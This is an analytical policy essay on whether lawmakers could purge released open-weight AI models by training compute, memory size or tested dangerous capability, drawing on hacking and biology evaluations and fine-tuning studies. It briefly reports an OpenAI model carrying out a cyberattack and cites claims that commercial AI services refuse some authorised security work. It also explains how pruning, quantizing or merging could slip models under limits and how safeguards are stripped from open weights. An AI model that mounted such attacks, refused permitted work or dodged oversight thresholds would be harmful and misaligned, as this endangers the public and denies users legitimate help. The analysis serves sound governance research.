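In July, after an OpenAI model carried out a cyberattack, House members proposed an AI "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a similar power, with an appeal to the federal courts (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to come under it.

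Lawmakers have good practical reasons to concentrate on developers, who are few, have offices and revenue, and can stop a release before thousands of people have the file. A purge of released models would need a different kind of law, one that imposes duties on the companies that host weights and the people who store them. The nearest existing equivalent is the European Commission's power to request a recall, but that request would go to the developer.

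## Can released models be sorted by training compute or size?

A law that made people delete some models but let them keep others would need a way to tell them apart. Europe's AI Act, the American state laws and MIRI's draft treaty all use training compute to decide which models or training runs they cover, so legislators would probably try that first. They might also consider size, because the largest models need expensive machines that officials could look for.

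### How to estimate training compute

Anyone who knows how many parameters a model has, and how many tokens of text its developer trained it on, can estimate its training compute. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the rule of thumb mentioned earlier:

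training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only part of themselves at a time. A model of this kind, known as a mixture of experts, contains many separate blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. The formula should include only these active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

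6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An official who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would estimate about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the official would classify a legal model as illegal.

The formula works well when developers publish both numbers. It gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. According to the database *Compute-intensive models*, Meta reported the same figure. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

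### Ten models and four limits

The table below applies four possible limits to ten open-weight models. Most of the numbers come from Epoch AI, whose capability score combines many benchmarks. The scores date from August 2026 and use a different scale from the index described earlier. For comparison, the original GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model from June 2026, scores 161. The compute figure for the smallest model comes from applying the formula to the numbers in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from November.

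| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Limit of 10²³ | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | Nov 2026 | 2.7 × 10²² | no score | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Llama 2-70B | Jul 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113 | purge | keep | keep | keep |
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 131 | purge | keep | keep | keep |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 115 | purge | purge | keep | keep |
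| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140 | purge | purge | keep | keep |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 | purge | purge | keep | keep |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 | purge | purge | keep | keep |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 | purge | purge | keep | keep |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 | purge | purge | purge | keep |
| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | unknown | 153 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

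None of the four limits sorts these models well. At 10²³, people would lose every model except one small enough to run on a phone. At 10²⁴, they could keep Phi-4 but would have to delete Llama 3.1-8B, which is much weaker. At 10²⁵, the only model they would certainly lose is Llama 3.1-405B, which scores 21 points lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 10²⁶, they could keep every model whose training compute is known.

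Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP included two other well-known open models, Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2, both released in 2024. A purge at that threshold would therefore have mainly affected older models that people had less and less reason to use.

### Why compute misleads

Training compute is a decent guide to capability among models that one developer built at the same time. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The smallest took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 115, the middle one took 7.9 × 10²⁴ and scores 125, and the largest took 3.8 × 10²⁵ and scores 129.

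Training compute is an unreliable way to compare the capability of models from different years, because developers find better data and methods. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that the model's design and training recipe turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. A ban on new development would slow these improvements, but the models people had already downloaded would still come from different years.

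Distillation can produce large differences in training compute even between models of about the same age and capability. Phi-4 came out five months after Llama 3.1-405B and took about one-fortieth of the compute. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for their scores overlap, so the two are roughly equal in capability. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text that GPT-4 had generated, but Phi-4's compute total excludes the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

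A law could add the teacher model's compute to the student's, but it would be hard to decide when to do so. Text written by AI is all over the internet, so almost any recent model has learned something from stronger ones. If officials counted every such case, they might have to purge tiny models, but to count only deliberate distillation they would need records of where the training data came from, which developers of open-weight models rarely publish.

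The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 15 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens using about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers trained twelve specialist models and then distilled them into one. On a test of Korean office work, the distilled model essentially matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took about eleven times as much compute. This was only one test, in a field the developers were targeting, so Solar Open 2 may well be weaker elsewhere. But a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might ban DeepSeek-V4-Pro while allowing a model that can do some of the same jobs.

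Whether a 10²⁴ threshold would spare Solar Open 2 depends on which training officials count. The estimate of 9 × 10²³ covers only the first large training run. If post-training and the twelve specialist models added another 12%, the total would cross 10²⁴. The developers also copied about 2.3% of the new model's parameters from its predecessor, so the law would also need a rule on whether to count the predecessor's training.

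Developers also run many experiments before the final training run. The usual estimate of a model's training compute leaves these out, even though they help the final run work so well. Epoch's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

### Missing figures and altered copies

GLM-5.2 has the highest score in the table, and nobody outside Z.ai can say with confidence which limits it would pass. When a model's compute is undisclosed, Epoch sometimes estimates it from benchmark results. It fits a curve relating compute to performance for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed figure. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for one of them, DeepSeek-V2, was too high by a factor of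 4.6.

Epoch does not estimate training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on how much computing power they use while doing so. The method would also be an odd basis for deciding which released models to remove. Officials would use test results to guess a model's training compute, then use that guess to decide whether the model was too capable, when they could decide that directly from the test results.

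Even a small gap in the record can make it unclear whether a model is over the limit. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it did not give the number of active parameters. One outside estimate, in the LessWrong post *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, was 65 billion. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, later gave 104 billion, but not the number of training tokens. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for Kimi K2, the formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit of 10²⁵. More than about 16 trillion tokens would put Kimi K3 over it. Someone with the weights could count the parameters but could not determine the number of training tokens from them.

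Altered copies also complicate sorting by compute. If somebody prunes Llama 3.1-405B, removing the less useful parameters until 100 billion are left, the formula gives 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smaller model. That is below 10²⁵, even though Meta's original training run used four times as much compute. The law would have to attach the original figure to every copy, and officials would need some way to recognise copies.

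People can also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing power. Two programmers might each fine-tune DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly, and a third might merge the results. If officials add up the training compute of both fine-tuned models, the merged model has about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is illegal, even though the two models it came from are legal. If they count the shared original run only once, the total stays below 10²⁵. The second method seems fairer, but it requires knowing which earlier models every model was made from.

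### The debate over compute thresholds

Researchers were already debating these problems in 2024, mostly about new models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute was the best measure then available for finding potentially dangerous models, because it tends to rise with capability, can be quantified, lets officials act early, and can be checked by outsiders. They accepted that it was an imperfect guide to risk and wanted governments to use it as a first filter, followed by tests, not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do.

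Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", in a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes. For example, developers can make small models stronger by using better data or by using more compute when the models answer.

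Results since then mostly support Hooker on the question that matters for a purge. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each match or beat a model trained with many times their compute. Heim and Koessler's narrower claim has held up better, since a developer that trains with much more compute than it used last time is still likely to get a stronger model. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some researchers favour compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would combine them with measures closer to the risks.

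Compute is hard to replace as a measure for a ban on new training, though, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. To stop a dangerous training run, an inspector has to judge it by what is visible beforehand, such as the number of chips and how long they will run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development worldwide, defends compute thresholds partly because they allow governments to step in early.

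This reason no longer applies once a developer has released the weights, because officials can download the model and test it on difficult tasks. They don't need to predict its abilities from the size of the training run, which may be harder to establish than the abilities themselves. A rule that sorts released models by compute therefore has the measure's inaccuracy without its main benefit.

Compute still has two advantages. A model's training compute does not change when somebody discovers a better prompt, so a holder needs to look up a reliable figure only once. Tests can also miss dangers, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects them as the main threshold for a pause. But a compute limit would miss many of the same dangers, and compute does not even rank the models in the table correctly by general ability.

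Training compute would be more useful for deciding which models to test. People have published far more models than any agency could examine closely, and most are small. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that compute thresholds are a useful first screen while models are being trained, but are not a system for governing them afterwards. A government could skip testing models trained with very little compute, unless it had reason for concern, and test the rest. It would need to watch for distilled models, since these are the most likely to be stronger than their compute suggests.

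### Using memory as the limit

Size has one practical advantage over training compute, which is that anyone with the file can measure it. Size also determines what sort of machine can run the model. To work at normal speed, a model needs all its weights in fast memory, including the parameters that are inactive for a given token, because the next token may need them. The amount is easy to calculate:

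memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The number of bits is how precisely the file stores each parameter. Developers often train at 16 bits, and they or their users can then compress the weights to 8 or 4 bits (quantization), usually with some loss of quality. The next table shows how much memory the weights alone would take up.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
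|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Moonshot's model card confirms that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that the company released the weights in a four-bit format called MXFP4. The format also stores a small scaling factor for every 32 parameters, so the weights would take up about 1,490 GB if Moonshot used MXFP4 for all of them. The model needs more memory for the text it is processing.

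The MIRI draft lets people keep up to sixteen H100 chips unregistered. Together these hold 1,280 GB, so Kimi K3 is at least 120 GB too large. Every other model in the table would fit at four bits per weight, so a law that purged only models too large for sixteen H100s would spare nearly all of today's open models. The law would also have to specify the precision, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro would not fit at eight bits per weight.

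### The limit on chips and the limit on memory

MIRI's original limit was on processing power, and some chips have much more memory than others with the same processing power. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H200s would stay within the original limit and have 2,256 GB of memory, more than enough for Kimi K3.

In April 2026, MIRI closed this gap while trying to solve a different problem. A group could train a banned model by spreading the work over many small clusters, each below the limit, and connecting them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. MIRI calculated that this rule would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require five times as many sites, which would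 make the scheme easier to detect.

Under the new definition, a person could keep at most nine H200s without registering them, and Kimi K3 would no longer fit on an unregistered cluster. The owner of a larger cluster could still run it in a monitored facility. A memory limit would therefore separate models that people can run privately from those they can run only under inspection. Nobody would have to delete any models, a requirement that would be hard to enforce because a disk that can hold Kimi K3 is cheap and easy to hide.

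The limit works best against companies that rent out access to very large models. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more chips for efficiency. The model can run on fewer, but a business with many customers would probably want 64 or more. Such a business needs a website and a way to take payments, so officials could find it without searching for chips.

A memory limit would be harder to enforce on private clusters. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post about a 2026 paper on detecting secret AI projects, estimates that enforcement probably fails below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if nobody is hiding the chips. Sixteen H100s are about 1/600 of that, and the 64 chips Moonshot recommends would still be far below it. MIRI hopes to track most chips from the start of the agreement, using sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. Without that tracking, a memory limit would mainly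 restrict people who comply voluntarily.

### How compression and better hardware weaken the limit

Kimi K3 is only slightly too large for sixteen H100s, which hold 1,280 GB. Storing its weights at three bits per parameter instead of four would shrink them to 1,050 GB, and pruning about 9% of the parameters would also make them fit. Either change would probably reduce the model's quality somewhat, since Moonshot has already trained it to work at four bits, but a user who only wanted to avoid registration might accept that.

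People can also run a model without keeping all of it in fast memory. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, which take up about 52 GB at four bits. A user could leave the rest in a server's ordinary memory and have the processor fetch parameters as needed. This is much slower, so it wouldn't work for a busy service, but it might for one person willing to wait overnight.

Consumer machines make the definition even harder to apply. In 2025, Apple sold a desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor could use directly. Three of these would have 1,536 GB, in principle enough to hold Kimi K3, and would cost far less than sixteen H100s. It is unclear whether they would count, because MIRI's new definition refers to "accelerator memory", while its explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, a more expensive kind that Apple's desktops do not have.

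Developers have been putting more training into smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. In an extreme case, the smallest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 5,700 tokens per parameter. Training a small model for longer costs the developer more at the start, but everyone who uses it afterwards can run it on a cheaper machine. As a result, a model's size is becoming a less reliable indicator of what it can do. Phi-4 is about as capable as Llama 3.1-405B and needs one twenty-ninth of the memory.

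A legislator could lower the limit. To keep a four-bit copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro off unregistered machines, the limit would have to be below 800 GB, the memory of ten H100s. For DeepSeek-V3, it would have to be below 336 GB, which is less than the memory of one of those Apple desktops.

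## Can released models be sorted by what they can do?

Legislators worry about what people could do with a released model, which training compute and memory measure only indirectly. Under a capability threshold, officials would measure this directly by testing each model on dangerous tasks, and any model that scored above a set level would lose its exemption from the ban.

The tests would cover at least biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) adds the risk of losing control of an AI system. The framework would use training compute and company finances to decide which developers must test their models, but Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

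### Absolute and relative lines

An absolute line stays at the same level whatever other models can do. A relative line moves with the models officials compare against.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can write working attacks on part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). With an absolute line at 30%, people could keep GLM-5.2 but would have to delete Kimi K3. They could keep both if the line were half the American average, or about 38%. If the American models later averaged 90%, that line would rise to 45%, and people could keep a model scoring 40% even though it would be as dangerous as before.

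Developers often compare a new model with those people can already download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the company asked whether attackers could raise it to "High" capability, an absolute level in OpenAI's safety rules, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices real help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a programming model assessed under Meta's safety rules, found that the model did no better than similar open models on chemical and biological tests, and so judged that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk.

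This comparison makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release another model. For a purge it is circular, because the strongest public model would always pass by comparison with itself. It also allows danger to build up slowly. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level. A law that orders people to delete existing models therefore needs an absolute threshold.

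### Testing for hacking

AISI tests models' hacking ability with The Last Ones, the simulated company network of about 20 machines described earlier. The model starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. The model can use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt, and testers record how far it gets.

The table shows results that UK AISI and CAISI published in July 2026, with Shen's average for the American models on ExploitBench.

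| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench: overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench: targets fully hijacked, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as making the browser software crash. Kimi K3 earned 32% this way without fully hijacking any target. A threshold of 30% would therefore ban it, but one based on completed hijacks would not. Yet Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security testing company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models but had no verified solves on the company's harder set of challenges. Legislators would have to decide which of these results matters.

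Open models have improved since then. Moonshot AI gave Kimi K3 more post-training and released the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The models performed about equally, and neither completed AISI's hardest network. A threshold at Mythos 5's level would probably have exempted every open-weight model in the summer, but not Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

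Moonshot had said in October that it had reduced the new model's hacking ability, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. The model might otherwise have been even stronger, but officials could not have learned from the announcement how much hacking ability remained.

### Testing for biology

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether a model can solve practical problems in virus laboratories. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says that 57 virologists helped write its 322 multiple-choice questions. A typical question describes a failed experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong. The answers were meant to be impossible to find online.

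Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's closed model o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Wallace and colleagues later had SecureBio run this test and three others on a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned for biology. On average, it did about as well as o3 across the four tests. A threshold set at human expert level might therefore have covered an open-weight model as early as August 2025.

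Tests of biological risk may not measure the danger of somebody making a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines this question. A person who gets a correct answer from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* also describes many of the tests as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already score so high that the tests barely distinguish them.

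Some tests are also easy to game. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on a widely used biology test with four options per question, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Reports on newer open models often measure something other than capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measured how often the model answered sensitive biological questions and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an American open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. People can remove the safeguards from open weights, so a capability threshold should be based on what a model can do without them.

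### Testing for AI research

MIRI's exemption for old models is based on the assumption that they cannot substantially automate AI development. The research group METR measures a related quantity, the time horizon. It estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A law could ban models with a time horizon above, say, one working week.

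METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the group skips some releases because its capacity is limited. A regulator therefore could not count on finding a METR score for every open model. Developers publish their own results, but these mostly concern programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%.

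Moonshot also describes an experiment closer to research. Kimi K3.1 Pro trained a controller for a simulated human body. At first the body fell over within seconds. The model studied the results, changed the training and tried again. After 167 rounds of work, the body could walk for 11.2 seconds. When one kind of change stopped helping, the model tested the simulator to find out why. Machine-learning researchers work in much the same way. But Moonshot chose this example, and officials can't tell from one success how often the model would succeed at similar work.

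The gap is wider on private tests in programming too. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 89.6%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

### What testers can draw out

A test can prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. A low score may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or left out a useful tool. When CAISI ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, the scores fell by 5–10%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says its results probably underestimate open models slightly, because AISI did not tune its methods to each model.

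A regulator who tests only the released version of a model can miss dangerous abilities, because results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it for biology and stopped it from refusing, it scored higher than human experts, who get about 20%.

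### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues did this fine-tuning before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, to find out how much harm an attacker could do with the model. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could not train such a model from scratch. Taking the attacker's role, they used OpenAI's best training methods to train one version on biology problems with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

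The comparison models were o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse than o3 on the others. It generally scored higher than the other open models, though often only slightly. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

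The hacking version improved very little. It scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little risk. OpenAI's safety advisers agreed that the altered model did not reach "High", and the company published the weights.

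This is a far better basis for sparing a model than testing only the published version, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI was judging its own product. It used fairly simple tools and small sets of training data, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. It did not fine-tune the three rival models, so the comparison may understate their worst cases. It also did not try to improve gpt-oss at AI research, because it thought the model was far below the "High" level there.

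The study is also more than a year old. In July 2025, OpenAI had already treated a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology as a precaution. If open models trail closed ones by ten months or less in biology too, the best of them probably reached that level by about May 2026. Nobody has published a comparable worst-case study of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a ban that set its threshold at OpenAI's "High" level could well require people to delete today's strongest open-weight models.

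### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some developers try to make models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but this had no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more thoroughly. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge but no better than chance on one version of the biological threat test.

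O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one such safeguard, but it did not affect the filtered models' biological knowledge.

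The attack was small, though, taking about 17 hours on two H200 chips. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 8,000 times less than MIRI's limit for altering an old model. The filter might not survive an attack that used all the compute that limit allows.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could find the answer. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. The researchers add that a model may offer little extra help if the user could have found the same text with a search engine.

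Filtering is less promising for hacking because the skill overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management. A developer who filtered out enough material to prevent hacking might end up with a poor programming assistant.

Filtering cannot fix a model that people have already downloaded, because the knowledge is already in the weights. But a government that banned a popular small model could approve a filtered one for the people who had relied on it. Training one of the filtered models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the MIRI draft would permit with inspections.

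### Amodei's proposal and its critics

In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, and he wants to use the results to determine how risky open models are. He disputes the claim in Nvidia's open letter that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, and fears the reverse is true in biology. An attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. His proposal would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, and he thinks it would work only if China took part.

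Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good. Masnick expects open models to become basic infrastructure, as Linux did, and thinks restrictions would lead people to build on foreign models instead.

Testing would affect open models more severely than closed ones. If a closed model fails a hacking test, its developer can add safeguards and perhaps still sell access. For an open-weight model, the only reliable response may be not to release the weights. A mandatory test with a strict pass mark would therefore ban the most dangerous open models, which are often also the most useful, but not a small model that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves.

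*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes a position between the two. It notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team, and it supports an exemption for smaller developers. It argues that AI companies should not set the threshold alone, and that a rule based on capability is easier to justify legally than one based on whether the weights are open.

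Amodei's proposal would test models before release. A purge would apply the same kind of test to models people already have and penalize the holders of those that fail. Mark MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, argues that a government that tests models must be willing to ban those that fail. He also argues that criminals might not find copies easily, because a ban could cover the websites that host the weights and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run them.

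### Who would test, and what mistakes would cost

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers. Old models may need to be tested this way because their developers may have gone out of business or may see no reason to pay for a test. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government could rate independent evaluators and assign them to companies at random, so that a company could not choose the most lenient one. For released models, the government would probably also have to pay the evaluators.

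The standard tests are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with each of 1,000 altered copies of GLM-5.2 would cost $460,000, not counting staff. But repeating OpenAI's worst-case study for every copy, at $1 million each, would cost $1 billion.

Officials could avoid most of this by doing the expensive study once for each original model. A study of what an attacker could achieve with $1 million of fine-tuning would also cover nearly every version fine-tuned for less, so the accountancy firm's version would need no test of its own. Officials would still need to look at copies that somebody had spent more than that to improve or had trained on the outputs of a stronger model.

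Officials would misjudge some models. If they allowed a dangerous one, they could ban it later, but by then more people would have copies. If they banned a harmless one, businesses would lose a useful tool until the government corrected the error. The government could limit the harm from mistaken bans by keeping a copy of every banned model, so that it could return those it should have allowed.

Misjudging models' hacking ability would particularly hurt defenders. Mishcon de Reya writes that commercial AI services regularly refuse some authorised security work, such as reproducing an attack on a client's system. Running an open model is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

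Repeating tests would prevent some errors. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in the later joint assessment with AISI, so a 23% threshold would have banned it under one result but not the other. Chance matters even more when a model rarely succeeds. A law might ban any model that completed The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts, which Kimi K3 did once. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, it would fail all ten, and so stay legal, about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Thirty attempts would reduce the chance of missing it to about 4% and, at GLM-5.2's price, would cost about $1,400.

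## How far can fine-tuning raise an older model?

A model that falls below a capability threshold today may exceed it after somebody retrains it. Under a ban, people would still have the released models and the known methods of post-training. Those methods can greatly improve a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, is Kimi K3 with more post-training. Lawmakers could limit how much computation people may use for post-training, but some large improvements require almost none.

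### Three ways to retrain a model

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on examples of good answers, adjusting its weights to make similar answers more likely. A few thousand examples can teach a format or a way of working through problems, but they are a poor way to add a body of knowledge the model lacks, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they tried to restore biology knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data.

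Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers if there is a way to check its attempts, such as a program that marks solutions right or wrong. If every attempt fails, there are no successes to reinforce. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that, to deal with this, the company Prime Intellect sorted problems by how often the model solved them and discarded attempts at those it always or never solved.

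In distillation, a stronger model supplies the examples, so the student model can learn approaches it would not have found in its own attempts. Distillation can also take much less computing than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek also distilled reasoning from the R1 series into the chat version of DeepSeek-V3, and all of that version's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

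### Does reinforcement learning create new skills?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only brings out existing skills, a regulator could estimate how capable a model might become with this training by giving the model, as released, hundreds of tries at each problem. If it creates new skills, that estimate would be too low.

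The usual measure is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

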